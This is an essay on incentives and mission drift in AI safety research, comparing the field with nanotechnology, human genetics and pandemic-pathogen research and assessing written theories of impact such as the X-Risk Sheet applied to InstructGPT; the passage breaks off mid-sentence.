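Few of the claims about incentives rest on data, but arXiv, the preprint server where most AI papers first appear, publishes its submission counts. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October.

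These figures suggest that a paper now takes less work to produce, but they cover all the sciences on arXiv, so they don't show that safety researchers in particular are chasing publications. If papers do take less work, an employer can learn less from a long list of them than before, and an employer who still hires by the length of the list is using a lower ρ. The cap probably does little about this, because few people ever submitted more than two papers a month.

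The evidence on conference standards is thinner. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blog post, reviews a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann on the alignment problem in deep learning. It reports that the paper's conference reviewers liked it but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". Any argument about AI systems that nobody has built is bound to be speculative, so a rule against speculation would exclude a lot of work on catastrophic risk. But this is a single decision, and ICLR, a leading conference, published the paper in 2024.

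Accounts of short fellowships and grants are more consistent. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one junior researcher wrote that almost everyone at that stage grinds out papers for longer than they should. The researcher thought a first good paper was worth having because it shows employers that a person can do the work, but would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Someone involved in running MATS largely agreed. They thought participants should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to fund some of them for one or two years without a deadline every six months. Their agreement is some evidence of the problem, since people who run a programme have little reason to exaggerate its faults.

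Another reader pointed to France, which has unusually many permanent academic posts for its size and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. Secure jobs may well let people attempt harder problems. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, while a funder who gave alignment researchers the same security would find it harder to tell whether they had used it well.

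Newcomers also copy whoever has the highest status. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter said this had happened with research on control. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had taken up the subject for reasons specific to its own position. Many junior people followed without understanding those reasons and, in the commenter's view, largely wasted their time. Their grants and training programmes put pressure on them to be running experiments by about the third day, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading. The commenter suspected that mentors would have welcomed a request for that reading time, in which case part of the pressure was imaginary.

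Tracking where the graduates of these programmes end up would be a good test of the selection model, but counting how many have jobs in safety is not enough, since Alice and Bob both do. A programme would need to record which problem each person started on, what they were doing two years later, and why they had switched or left.

Ngo's account of the influence of prestige is the most credible, because it reflects badly on him. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post that had questioned the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

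Companies also decide what their researchers can say in public. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, described the rules in a comment on Ngo's essay. The aim was to get positive attention or none. Staff who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting, and closer monitoring afterwards. The communications team guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk science-fiction alarmism, saying that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", and moving on to health or climate. The safety team could publish more only after months of internal lobbying, and what it published had to suit the communications team. The resistance came more from middle management than from the top, and it eased as safety work gained status.

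This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, the rules discouraged the work that a company's safety team is best placed to do. A study showing that the company's own systems are dangerous may be the most valuable kind, but it is also the most likely to attract unwelcome attention.

### No credit for work withheld

Researchers get no publications from a project they keep secret, however much good the secrecy does. Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group ACS, made this point to Ngo about ideas for improving language models that ACS had decided not to publish. He added that the same problem affects people. Daniel Kokotajlo became widely admired for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. Kulveit argued that with even more foresight, Kokotajlo would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have listened to him. Ngo accepted that this applied to him too, since he owes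 much of his money and prestige to having worked at OpenAI.

Another commenter noted that outsiders usually can't tell whether someone turned down a job at a leading laboratory or could not have got one. Habryka replied that among the people around him, having worked at such a laboratory counts seriously against someone. That may be true of one circle in Berkeley, but being respected there doesn't provide a salary.

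One reader told Kulveit that anyone who really believed AI might kill everyone would find the sacrifice easy. Kulveit thought this was true of a few dozen people he knew, but said that in most people the rewards gradually change what they believe, until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't prevent this, because clever people think of better justifications. So he would rather change the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice.

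These incentives are difficult to change. One reader suggested that researchers publish a hash of each dangerous idea, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the idea but can later prove the researcher had written it down. A hash can establish the date, but not that the idea would have worked or that the researcher kept quiet for the sake of safety. Someone could also publish a hundred hashes and reveal only the idea that turned out to be right. Another reader thought it more practical to penalise harmful work than to reward restraint, since anyone can claim to have held back.

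Sam Marks of Anthropic pointed out that people can see the effects of what they did more easily than the effects of what they chose not to do. In hindsight, they will therefore tend to overrate activity, especially activity that gave them more power to act. Even people who held back may be unsure that it helped. One researcher had urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise the discovery that models do better when they write out their reasoning. Others soon made it common knowledge, and the researcher now doubts that staying quiet made much difference.

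The penalty for silence is sometimes temporary. Kulveit later wrote that ACS's funding had increased in 2026 and the group was growing reasonably fast.

### What publication brings

Researchers who favour publishing argue that it improves the work. Marks thinks that Ngo undervalues results other people can check, and that without them researchers fall for intellectual fads. A supporter of theoretical research similarly wrote in the discussion of Wentworth's post that a concrete experiment is one of the main ways to discover that a beautiful idea is wrong. Secrecy can also harm research. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported complained that the institute, which kept most of its work private, became something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier work by others.

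The history of adversarial examples shows that publication makes criticism possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will do it. Carlini and his colleagues could break 18 defences because the inventors had published them. But conference reviewers had accepted many defences without noticing that they failed, and the useful criticism came later, from a few people who specialised in it.

Publication also attracts talent and gives safety researchers influence over the rest of machine learning. The rapid growth in safety papers at leading conferences is unlikely to have happened if the field had shared its work only in private documents and forum posts. But if Wentworth is right about the median researcher, the newcomers also change the field's standards. When 400 people join a field of 100, the median researcher is a newcomer, and the rest of machine learning may influence safety research more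 than safety research influences it.

To include these benefits in the formula, suppose that publishing a project adds b standard deviations to its impact through criticism, recruits and influence. In the example with ρ at 0.2, the most publishable tenth of projects then averages 0.35 + b. To match the 1.75 that researchers could get by choosing for impact and publishing nothing, b would have to be 1.4, which is a large effect for publication alone. But researchers who choose for impact can also publish the results that are safe to share, and so get much of the benefit without letting reviewers pick their problems. This is easiest for people with secure jobs. A newcomer with six months of funding has to consider the next application when choosing what to work on.

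## Mission drift in nanotechnology, genetics and pathogen research

Other sciences also have short grants, cautious reviewers and fashionable topics, and most are much older than AI safety. If these pressures cause drift, those sciences should show it too. Critics say that nanotechnology gave up an ambitious aim for prestige, that human genetics kept to what was easiest to study, and that pandemic prevention may have added to the danger it was meant to reduce.

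### What Drexler proposed and what the government funded

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He meant machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He later called this molecular manufacturing. The book promised abundance, much longer lives and the settlement of space. It also warned that self-replicating machines might escape control and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Drexler thought the technology was coming whatever anyone did, and he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for it.

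Scientists took over the word "nanotechnology" but defined it by size. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the change through interviews, congressional hearings, news stories and two decades of Foresight newsletters. By October 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was offering funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as making and measuring things 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. That definition includes a good deal of chemistry, materials science and electronics. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option".

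Budgets also played a part. In the late 1990s, the US government was doubling its spending on biomedical research while its funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist recalled that a nanotechnology programme was one way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and over the next five years public funding for nanotechnology grew tenfold in both the United States and the European Union. The Foresight Institute received none of the government money. Its co-founder Christine Peterson had anticipated this in 1998, when she wrote that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding".

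The scientists who rejected Drexler's machines still used some of his language. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and the field's best-known spokesman, told Congress in 1999 that nanotechnology would revolutionise industry and people's lives. A commentary in The New Atlantis that sided with Drexler argued that politicians believed they were paying for his vision. It quoted a Texas congressman who spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Much of the money went to work that had little to do with self-replication, and early products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

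### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Smalley said that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in the field, but by 2001 he was publicly arguing that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In his view, a machine that placed atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the nearby atoms. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers. Much like enzymes and ribosomes in a cell, they would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler to explain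 any chemistry he had that was as precise as an enzyme's but didn't use water.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the intended molecules together and keep others apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He said that getting the right one requires something very like an enzyme to guide many atoms at once. He suspected that the reactions Drexler could rely on would make "a very, very short list". He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

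Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to what Drexler had proposed, but he asked a good question about how many reactions work reliably under mechanical control. Answering it required experimental results that neither man had. Drexler also called molecular manufacturing an engineering goal that "cannot be achieved by a collection of uncoordinated science projects". If he was right, federal agencies' grants to separate research groups would not have achieved it, even if the goal was sound.

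*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the exchange between Drexler and Smalley as a contest over whose research counted as nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation. Congress had settled part of that question shortly before their letters appeared.

### The study Congress dropped

The letters appeared on 1 December 2003, and the President signed a nanotechnology act two days later. The act authorised $3.7 billion over four years, according to Government Executive's *Nanotechnology bill called 'historic'* (2003).

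An earlier version of the law, the House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The reviewers were to identify the main barriers and, if they found it feasible, estimate when it might become commercially possible and recommend a research agenda. The final law, Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", a process that occurs when water freezes into ice and that manufacturers already used every day.

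According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted that the group asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the group's president, Mark Modzelewski, as saying that scientists and Congress had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". Congress still used the law to request advice on whether self-replicating machines needed safety guidelines, even though it did not ask whether anyone could build them.

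The reviewers looked at the wider question anyway. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found self-assembly feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity, but pointed out that it has no way to correct mistakes. If each of n parts has a chance p of going wrong, then

**share of products without a fault = (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each part has a 0.1 percent chance of being faulty, about 37 percent of products with 1,000 parts will have no faults, but only about 1 in 22,000 products with 10,000 parts will. Very complex products therefore need a process that sorts parts or corrects errors, and molecular manufacturing was one proposal for this.

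The committee neither endorsed nor dismissed Drexler's arguments for that proposal. They used accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas, and the speed and error rates such systems could reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee said the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan and recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. It also generously compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel, which appeared half a century before a rocket reached orbit.

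### Correction or drift?

Richard Jones, a physicist who worked in the field and advised a British funding agency, partly defends the scientists in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011). He agrees that existing fields had a clear incentive to relabel themselves as nanotechnology once money was attached to the word. But he rejects the story that dull scientists stole the name from visionaries. An engineer had used the word in 1974 for very precise machining, and a British government programme began in 1988. The fields that joined had their own aims, and some had already produced important results, such as new kinds of laser. He thinks *Engines of Creation* offered few details that anyone could base a laboratory programme on. He stresses that his account is a participant's view, not a systematic study.

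Jones's account makes it hard to call this drift, at least on the scientists' part. A chemist who studied small particles in 1995 and called the same work nanotechnology in 2005 had not moved away from any stated purpose. The initiative's official definition was about size. The meaning of the word had changed, and some politicians may have received a different kind of research from the kind they thought they were funding.

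This change was also a correction if molecular manufacturing was unsound, but nobody had shown that by 2003. The dropped study might not have settled the question, since the 2006 committee could not, but its instructions would at least have included writing a research agenda. The people who had it removed represented companies that wanted to avoid being associated with grey goo, so they had a reason to block the study whatever it would have found.

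### Why researchers keep studying the same genes

Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, biologists had good reason to keep studying the ones they knew, because finding a new gene could take years. "Too many roads not taken", a 2011 comment in *Nature* by Aled Edwards and colleagues, showed that they kept doing so after that reason had gone. More than 75 percent of protein research still concerned the 10 percent of proteins that were known before the genome was mapped. Edwards and colleagues attributed much of this to the fact that researchers study proteins they have a good chemical for switching on or off, and people make such chemicals for proteins that are already being studied. They wanted funders to pay for tools for the neglected proteins.

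Three years later, *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reported that more than a third of protein-coding genes still had almost no literature. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, then tried to explain the pattern with data from 36 sources. These are some of their figures:

| Group of human protein-coding genes | Finding |
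|---|---|
| The 5% with the most publications | Account for half of all publications |
| The 16% that researchers had reported on by 1991 | Account for 49% of the literature of 2015 |
| The 27% without a full publication of their own | 83% already have data that could help someone to start |

From the second row, a gene known by 1991 received about five times as much attention in 2015 as a gene discovered later.

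Stoeger and colleagues could predict how many papers had been published on a gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties (ρ = 0.64). Most of the predictive power came from 15 of the 430 properties they tried, such as how much of the gene's product the body makes. These were mostly properties that had made a gene easy to study with older methods. When they added the number of papers on the matching genes in animals such as mice and flies, ρ rose to 0.87.

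Biologists concentrated on certain genes partly because they had found the important ones first. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as links to disease in genome-wide surveys, but they received about 13 times as much attention. The properties that had made genes easy to find, together with the history of the matching animal genes, also predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) better (ρ = 0.70) than known links to disease did (ρ = 0.43). Until shortly before the study, nobody had followed up the gene with the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

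Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk. Their university, Northwestern, said in its announcement of the study that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who focused on poorly understood genes were 50 percent less likely to become independent researchers. This comparison can't show that the choice of genes caused the difference, but it fits the selection model, in which people who work on hard problems leave.

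A follow-up by Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, examined where neglected genes drop out of research. It looked at experiments that test thousands of genes at once, which should counter the tendency to study only familiar ones. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. Those 161 were far better studied than the rest, which is more telling than their small number, since no abstract has room for thousands of genes. The experiments had found neglected genes, but the researchers lost interest in them before writing up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same habit in work on a new disease.

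Fear of being ignored does not seem to justify focusing on popular genes. Since 2001, papers about less popular genes have tended to gain more citations, although Richardson and colleagues found no such advantage for the large surveys. This is compatible with the career penalty, because citation figures leave out students whose work on an unfamiliar gene yields no paper in four years.

Nobody decided to put off studying most of the genome, and most of these biologists never promised to study all of it, so few of them drifted from their own purpose. The failure belongs to the funders and institutions that wanted the whole genome explored. At the rate Stoeger and colleagues observed, studying every gene adequately would take at least another fifty years.

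### Research meant to prevent pandemics

By 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, so that health agencies could recognise the warning signs and prepare vaccines. In December, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked two journals to leave important details out of the teams' papers. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012.

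Anthony Fauci, Francis Collins and Gary Nabel, then senior officials at NIH, defended the research in the *Washington Post* as a risk worth taking. Critics replied that other methods could answer most of the useful questions without creating a new danger. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory doing such work for a year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that they had ignored his laboratory's precautions and that the true figure was less than once in billions of years. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, so a government could justify almost any policy by choosing between them.

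That same year, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review of whether each proposed experiment's benefits justified its risks. Reviewers considered only a handful of projects over the next few years. In 2023 the advisory board called for the rules to cover more research.

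The US Agency for International Development spent about $200 million on PREDICT, a ten-year programme begun in 2009 to search for viruses in wild animals. Its staff sampled animals and people in some 30 countries and found roughly 1,000 new viruses. In 2018 Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that such surveys could not predict pandemics and that the money should go to monitoring people for infections. Supporters of a larger search had estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses, which would mean PREDICT had found about 0.06 percent of them.

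PREDICT did not foresee COVID-19, but it had trained thousands of people and equipped laboratories. One of those laboratories, in Thailand, identified the first case found outside China. This was a real benefit, but it came from the ability to test patients, not from the list of viruses. A successor called DEEP VZN, announced in 2021 with a budget of $125 million, was meant to find thousands more viruses. The biologist Kevin Esvelt objected that publicly identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic would help anyone who wanted to start one. The agency ended the programme early in 2023, the *BMJ* reported that September.

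By then, the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had made the debate bitter. Many virologists trace the virus to the animal trade, while some US intelligence agencies lean toward a laboratory accident. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Supporters saw this as overdue after more than a decade of narrow rules. Many microbiologists feared that the order's definition was broad enough to stop work on vaccines and ordinary infections.

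The influenza experiments are a poor example of drift. The researchers knew about the danger, stated their purpose and argued that the benefits outweighed the danger, much as Christiano later did for RLHF. The researchers and their critics disagreed about every term in V = S − kC. PREDICT is a better candidate because it was named for prediction, but the easiest result to report was the number of viruses found. Even there, the problem was mainly that the project could not achieve its purpose, rather than that the purpose changed.

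### What is known about causes

Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation's means become its ends. Robert Merton described this in 1940 in officials who follow rules for their own sake. W. Keith Warner and A. Eugene Havens argued in 1968 that it is most likely when goals are intangible, because staff then turn to whatever they can count. In the 1950s David Sills studied an American polio charity that had to find a new cause once a vaccine worked. The charity replaced its goal deliberately, and could do so openly because everyone could see that the old goal had been met. AI safety researchers will probably never get such a clear sign that they have met theirs.

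Most of this literature consists of case studies, which can show how displacement happened in one organisation but not how often it happens. There is better evidence on how researchers respond to money. The economist Kyle Myers used NIH's calls for work on particular topics to estimate how much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction, and found that even a small move requires a large amount. This helps to explain what happened in nanotechnology, where adopting a new label was far easier than starting a new research programme.

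Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished NIH grant holders. The Hughes group produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved more often into new subjects. The institute picks its researchers carefully, so the groups may have differed in ways the comparison did not account for. Still, the result supports the suspicion that short grants keep researchers on familiar problems.

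In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three conditions for judging whether a goal suits a directed research programme. The technology should contain most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and research should build on an existing standard technique. Vaccines meet all three conditions, while methods of teaching children to read meet none of them well. Aligning AI systems more capable than people looks closer to teaching reading, especially in how hard it is to agree on whether a method works.

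### A small field without a single funder

The meaning of a label can drift without a central funder, as happened with "nanotechnology". The National Research Council noted that the National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated federal research but gave out no grants itself. Dozens of fields adopted the word, each for its own reasons. "AI safety" can broaden in the same way, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's deliberately broad definition shows. Small fields are more vulnerable to this drift than large ones, since within a few years newcomers can outnumber the people who coined the term.

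The point about tools also applies to AI safety. When Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders in 2024, it made one approach much cheaper for other researchers to study. Those who fund shared models, datasets and software in a young field also choose many of the problems it studies, perhaps without meaning to.

The comparison with genetics is weaker on how long neglect lasts. Biologists built up their habits over decades, around antibodies and laboratory animals that are expensive to replace, whereas DeepMind's interpretability team dropped its favourite method after about a year and a half. Geneticists also have a large advantage over AI safety researchers, because they have a complete list of the genes they are neglecting, while nobody can count the safety problems that have no papers.

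Of these precedents, the rules for pandemic pathogen research are the hardest to apply to AI research. The US government could pause risky virus experiments for three years because it funded them, and the pause did not bind privately funded work. Large AI companies fund most of their own research, so if a foundation stopped funding a safety project because it added to capabilities, the only effect might be that its researchers go to work for an AI company.

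## Would written theories of impact have prevented it?

A funder who can't stop a project can still ask the researchers to explain in writing how it will reduce risk. The argument for insisting on this goes roughly as follows:

1. Research that nobody examines follows its incentives.
2. Those incentives often point away from reducing risk.
3. A written theory of impact exposes the difference.
4. Once people see the difference, they change what they do.
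5. So funders and employers who demand written theories of impact will get less drift.

### Incentives and honest disagreement

Unexamined research tends to follow its incentives, as the accounts of short grants and of Ngo's own move to OpenAI suggest, but there are exceptions. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a reader pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory. This is surprising if alignment researchers mainly want prestige and influence. Ngo replied that the benefits of working at an AI company diminish after a few years. That may be true, but it makes his explanation harder to disprove, because both staying and leaving now fit it.

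It is less clear how often the incentives conflict with reducing risk. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a company's interests largely align with safety on that problem. Another reader thought self-deception explained less than Ngo believed, and that people mostly disagree about facts. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90 percent of all alignment work, for example, will worry less about making them more capable. If this reader is right, written theories would mostly reveal honest disagreements. That would still help a funder decide which assumptions to pay for.

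### The X-Risk Sheet, applied to InstructGPT

The X-Risk Sheet of Hendrycks and Mazeika has 15 questions. Seven require written answers, and the other eight are boxes to tick, where a tick is a warning sign. No single answer decides whether the work reduces risk. Here are short answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, based on what its researchers could have known in 2022:

| Question | Answer for InstructGPT |
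|---|---|
| 1. How should the work reduce existential risk? | Models learn what people want from an affordable number of judgments. Later methods build on this to supervise more capable systems. |
| 2. Which hazards does it reduce directly? | Models that pursue a badly specified goal or make things up |
| 3. Which indirect factors does it improve? | The cost of adding safety training to other models |
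| 4. When could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | When people with AI assistance recognise a disastrous plan and train a system not to carry it out. This requires the later methods to work. |
| 5. Are the results fragile? | No. They hold for models of up to 175 billion parameters. |
| 6. Is it implausible that AI could greatly outperform people at the task? | No |
| 7. Does it depend heavily on human reliability? | **Yes.** About 40 contractors supplied most of the judgments. |
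| 8. Does it strongly reduce capability or economic value? | No. Customers get a more useful model. |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | The model makes things up about half as often, and its scores on some standard tests fall slightly. |
| 10. How could it hasten capabilities or catastrophe? | Better products could attract investment and competitors. |
| 11. Does it advance ordinary capability tasks? | **Yes**, such as summarising and answering questions |
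| 12. Does it advance general goals, such as helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions? | **Yes**, both of these |
| 13. In people, does the skill go with general ability or education? | **Probably** |
| 14. Does safety improve along with capabilities, or because of them? | **Partly** |
| 15. What else is uncertain? | Whether debate and similar methods will work on models of this size |

Five of the eight boxes are ticked, including all four about capabilities, so the written questions reveal something that a before-and-after comparison on standard tests would have missed.

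Hendrycks and Mazeika saw the problem themselves in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, when they warned that training on people's preferences about tasks could make models more generally intelligent, "as users prefer smarter models". They suggested teaching models more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship. They also rejected the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term problems, arguing that many neglected problems could be studied without doing so and that the rest of the field would build more capable models anyway.

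But the sheet makes it easy to overlook the risks of commercial success. Question 8 is there because companies tend to abandon safety methods that make their products worse. This is sensible, but it means commercial appeal counts in a method's favour. Only question 10 gives researchers a natural place to mention that a popular product might speed up the whole industry, and they can easily answer it with something less awkward.

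The sheet is also weaker against drift toward irrelevance. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled one in for the paper that established the standard form of adversarial training. Their theory of impact was that a powerful AI system pursuing a flawed goal resembles an attacker because it will search for every flaw in that goal, so training the goal to withstand attacks could prevent a catastrophe. They conceded that the usual way of measuring small changes to images might not apply to goals, but expected the method to carry over "given a suitable distance metric". Nobody had such a metric. This was the weakest step in the theory, and the sheet records it without examining it further. Critics had already objected in 2018 that even the image version of the problem didn't match real attackers.

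Their instructions suggest, but don't require, that researchers state what would change their minds. The sheet for a paper on trojans, which are hidden functions planted in a network, comes closer to doing this. It says the work could prove irrelevant if planted trojans turn out to be very different from the hidden functions of advanced AI, which someone could eventually check.

A researcher on the safetywashing study argued in a comment on Ngo's essay that safety benchmarks should come with a measured correlation with capability, in place of verbal arguments for their relevance. Measurements are harder to distort than written arguments, and the study found problems that years of argument had not settled. But measuring that correlation would not have flagged InstructGPT, so funders need both measurements and written arguments.

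### When people ignore the critic

Exposing a weak theory often changes nothing. A colleague told everyone involved in WebGPT that its safety argument was poor, but the project went ahead. Researchers published thousands of papers on small changes to images after critics had explained in detail what was wrong with the problem. Researchers could ignore the criticism because conferences kept accepting the papers.

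DeepMind's interpretability team did change course after its sparse autoencoders failed a practical test. The people who ran that test also decided what the team would do next, and they had chosen the test because they expected the autoencoders to pass.

Ngo blames the wider community as well as individuals. In *What just happened?* he writes that people were afraid to criticise the powerful and made a habit of assuming good faith. Many privately doubted an argument without knowing how many others did too. A written theory could help because critics can quote it and everyone can see whether its author replies, but it does little for a junior employee who expects to suffer for asking.

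### Stating beliefs in advance

Ngo proposes a norm that people who make complicated decisions state in advance the beliefs behind those decisions, and say publicly if a belief turns out to be wrong or their reasons change. He prefers statements by individuals because nobody feels personally responsible for a group's statement.

Ngo's recollections of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, show what the norm is for. Around 2022 or 2023, Altman argued that faster progress in algorithms would be good for safety because it would reduce a potential overhang of unused computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind or had some other explanation, but Ngo's norm would have required him to give it.

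The same norm could have helped with RLHF. Christiano's plan relied on debate working on much smaller models than it turned out to need. Suppose he had written in 2017, "If debate doesn't work on our best models by 2020, we will stop refining RLHF and review the plan." The failure would have forced a decision before InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Instead, he published his retrospective after ChatGPT, when a review could no longer affect the product.

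The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has done something similar with forecasts of its own progress. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) looks back at 2016, when MIRI had expected significant progress on two topics and little on a third. The opposite happened. MIRI had since merged the three topics into one category, where the errors cancelled out and made the forecast look better than it was. MIRI pointed this out and said the result should count as several failed predictions. Few organisations volunteer such corrections. But these were forecasts of research progress, and a team can meet all such forecasts without reducing any risk.

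A researcher who will have to admit failure in public has a reason to cheat by choosing beliefs too vague to be proved wrong. For example, they could write "Human feedback will be useful for alignment", which almost no result could disprove, instead of a testable claim about debate on a particular size of model by a particular year. Funders would have to reject vague beliefs and avoid punishing people who honestly report that a belief was wrong.

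### Marks's publication test

Sam Marks of Anthropic uses a quicker check, which he described in a reply to *What just happened?*. If he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his research, he probably isn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win.

That is a useful test of motive, but it can't detect a capability externality that benefits everyone. In the formula V = S − kC, sharing a method with every developer increases both the safety gain, S, and the added capability, C. A researcher who thinks extra capability does little harm, and so sets k low, will happily share almost anything. As Marks himself points out, RLHF passes easily, since Christiano published it.

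Ngo compared the AI race to the years before the First World War, when each country could give a fairly reasonable argument for arming itself. Marks replied that some people in his position are more like engineers who improve weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy and thought it explained why Marks was finding it harder to publish, since an army would not want its enemies to have better targeting either. Marks would like AI companies to be required to spend substantial computing power on research they make public, which would at least prevent them from keeping all their safety work to themselves.

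### MIRI's decision not to publish by default

Most research groups publish unless somebody objects. MIRI adopted nearly the opposite rule. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that it would share less of its work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reports that most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result because it expected a specific benefit to safety, so the rule effectively required a small theory of impact for each publication.

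A commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions*, a short post that links to the announcement, called the policy sensible because it would help researchers focus. The policy also reduces researchers' incentive to choose problems that will please reviewers, since reviewers will never see the results.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported slow progress and said that the institute's research leaders were shifting much of their attention to finding more promising paths. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million that year. The data are hard to interpret, because the problems were very difficult and secrecy may have had nothing to do with the slow progress. MIRI did review its plan and say openly that it wasn't working, so this was an honest failure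 rather than drift.

Outsiders, however, could hardly test the theory behind work they couldn't read. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone suggested that MIRI could at least describe its secret projects by type, working hours and any later effects. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI did publish some lists, and that fear of accelerating AI wasn't the reason it didn't publish a complete list of its outputs and budget. Donors still have to rely largely on trust. Secrecy removes both a bad incentive and a source of criticism, so a closed group needs a trusted outsider who can read its work.

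MIRI is also a difficult case for anyone who wants researchers to explain step by step how each project would reduce risk. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares said in 2015 that its research was guided by what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". In a 2018 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky discouraged readers from drawing direct links between the research and its applications. MIRI avoided capabilities work more strictly than most, even though it gave less detailed reasons for its projects than the people who scaled up language models.

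### A theory as an excuse

This leads to the hardest objection, which is Ngo's own. RLHF, WebGPT and the early language models all had theories of impact, and in his view these theories did much of the damage. A motivated person can nearly always find a scenario in which the project helps. Suppose that a useless project looks good in any given scenario with probability p, and that its author can search through n independent scenarios. Then

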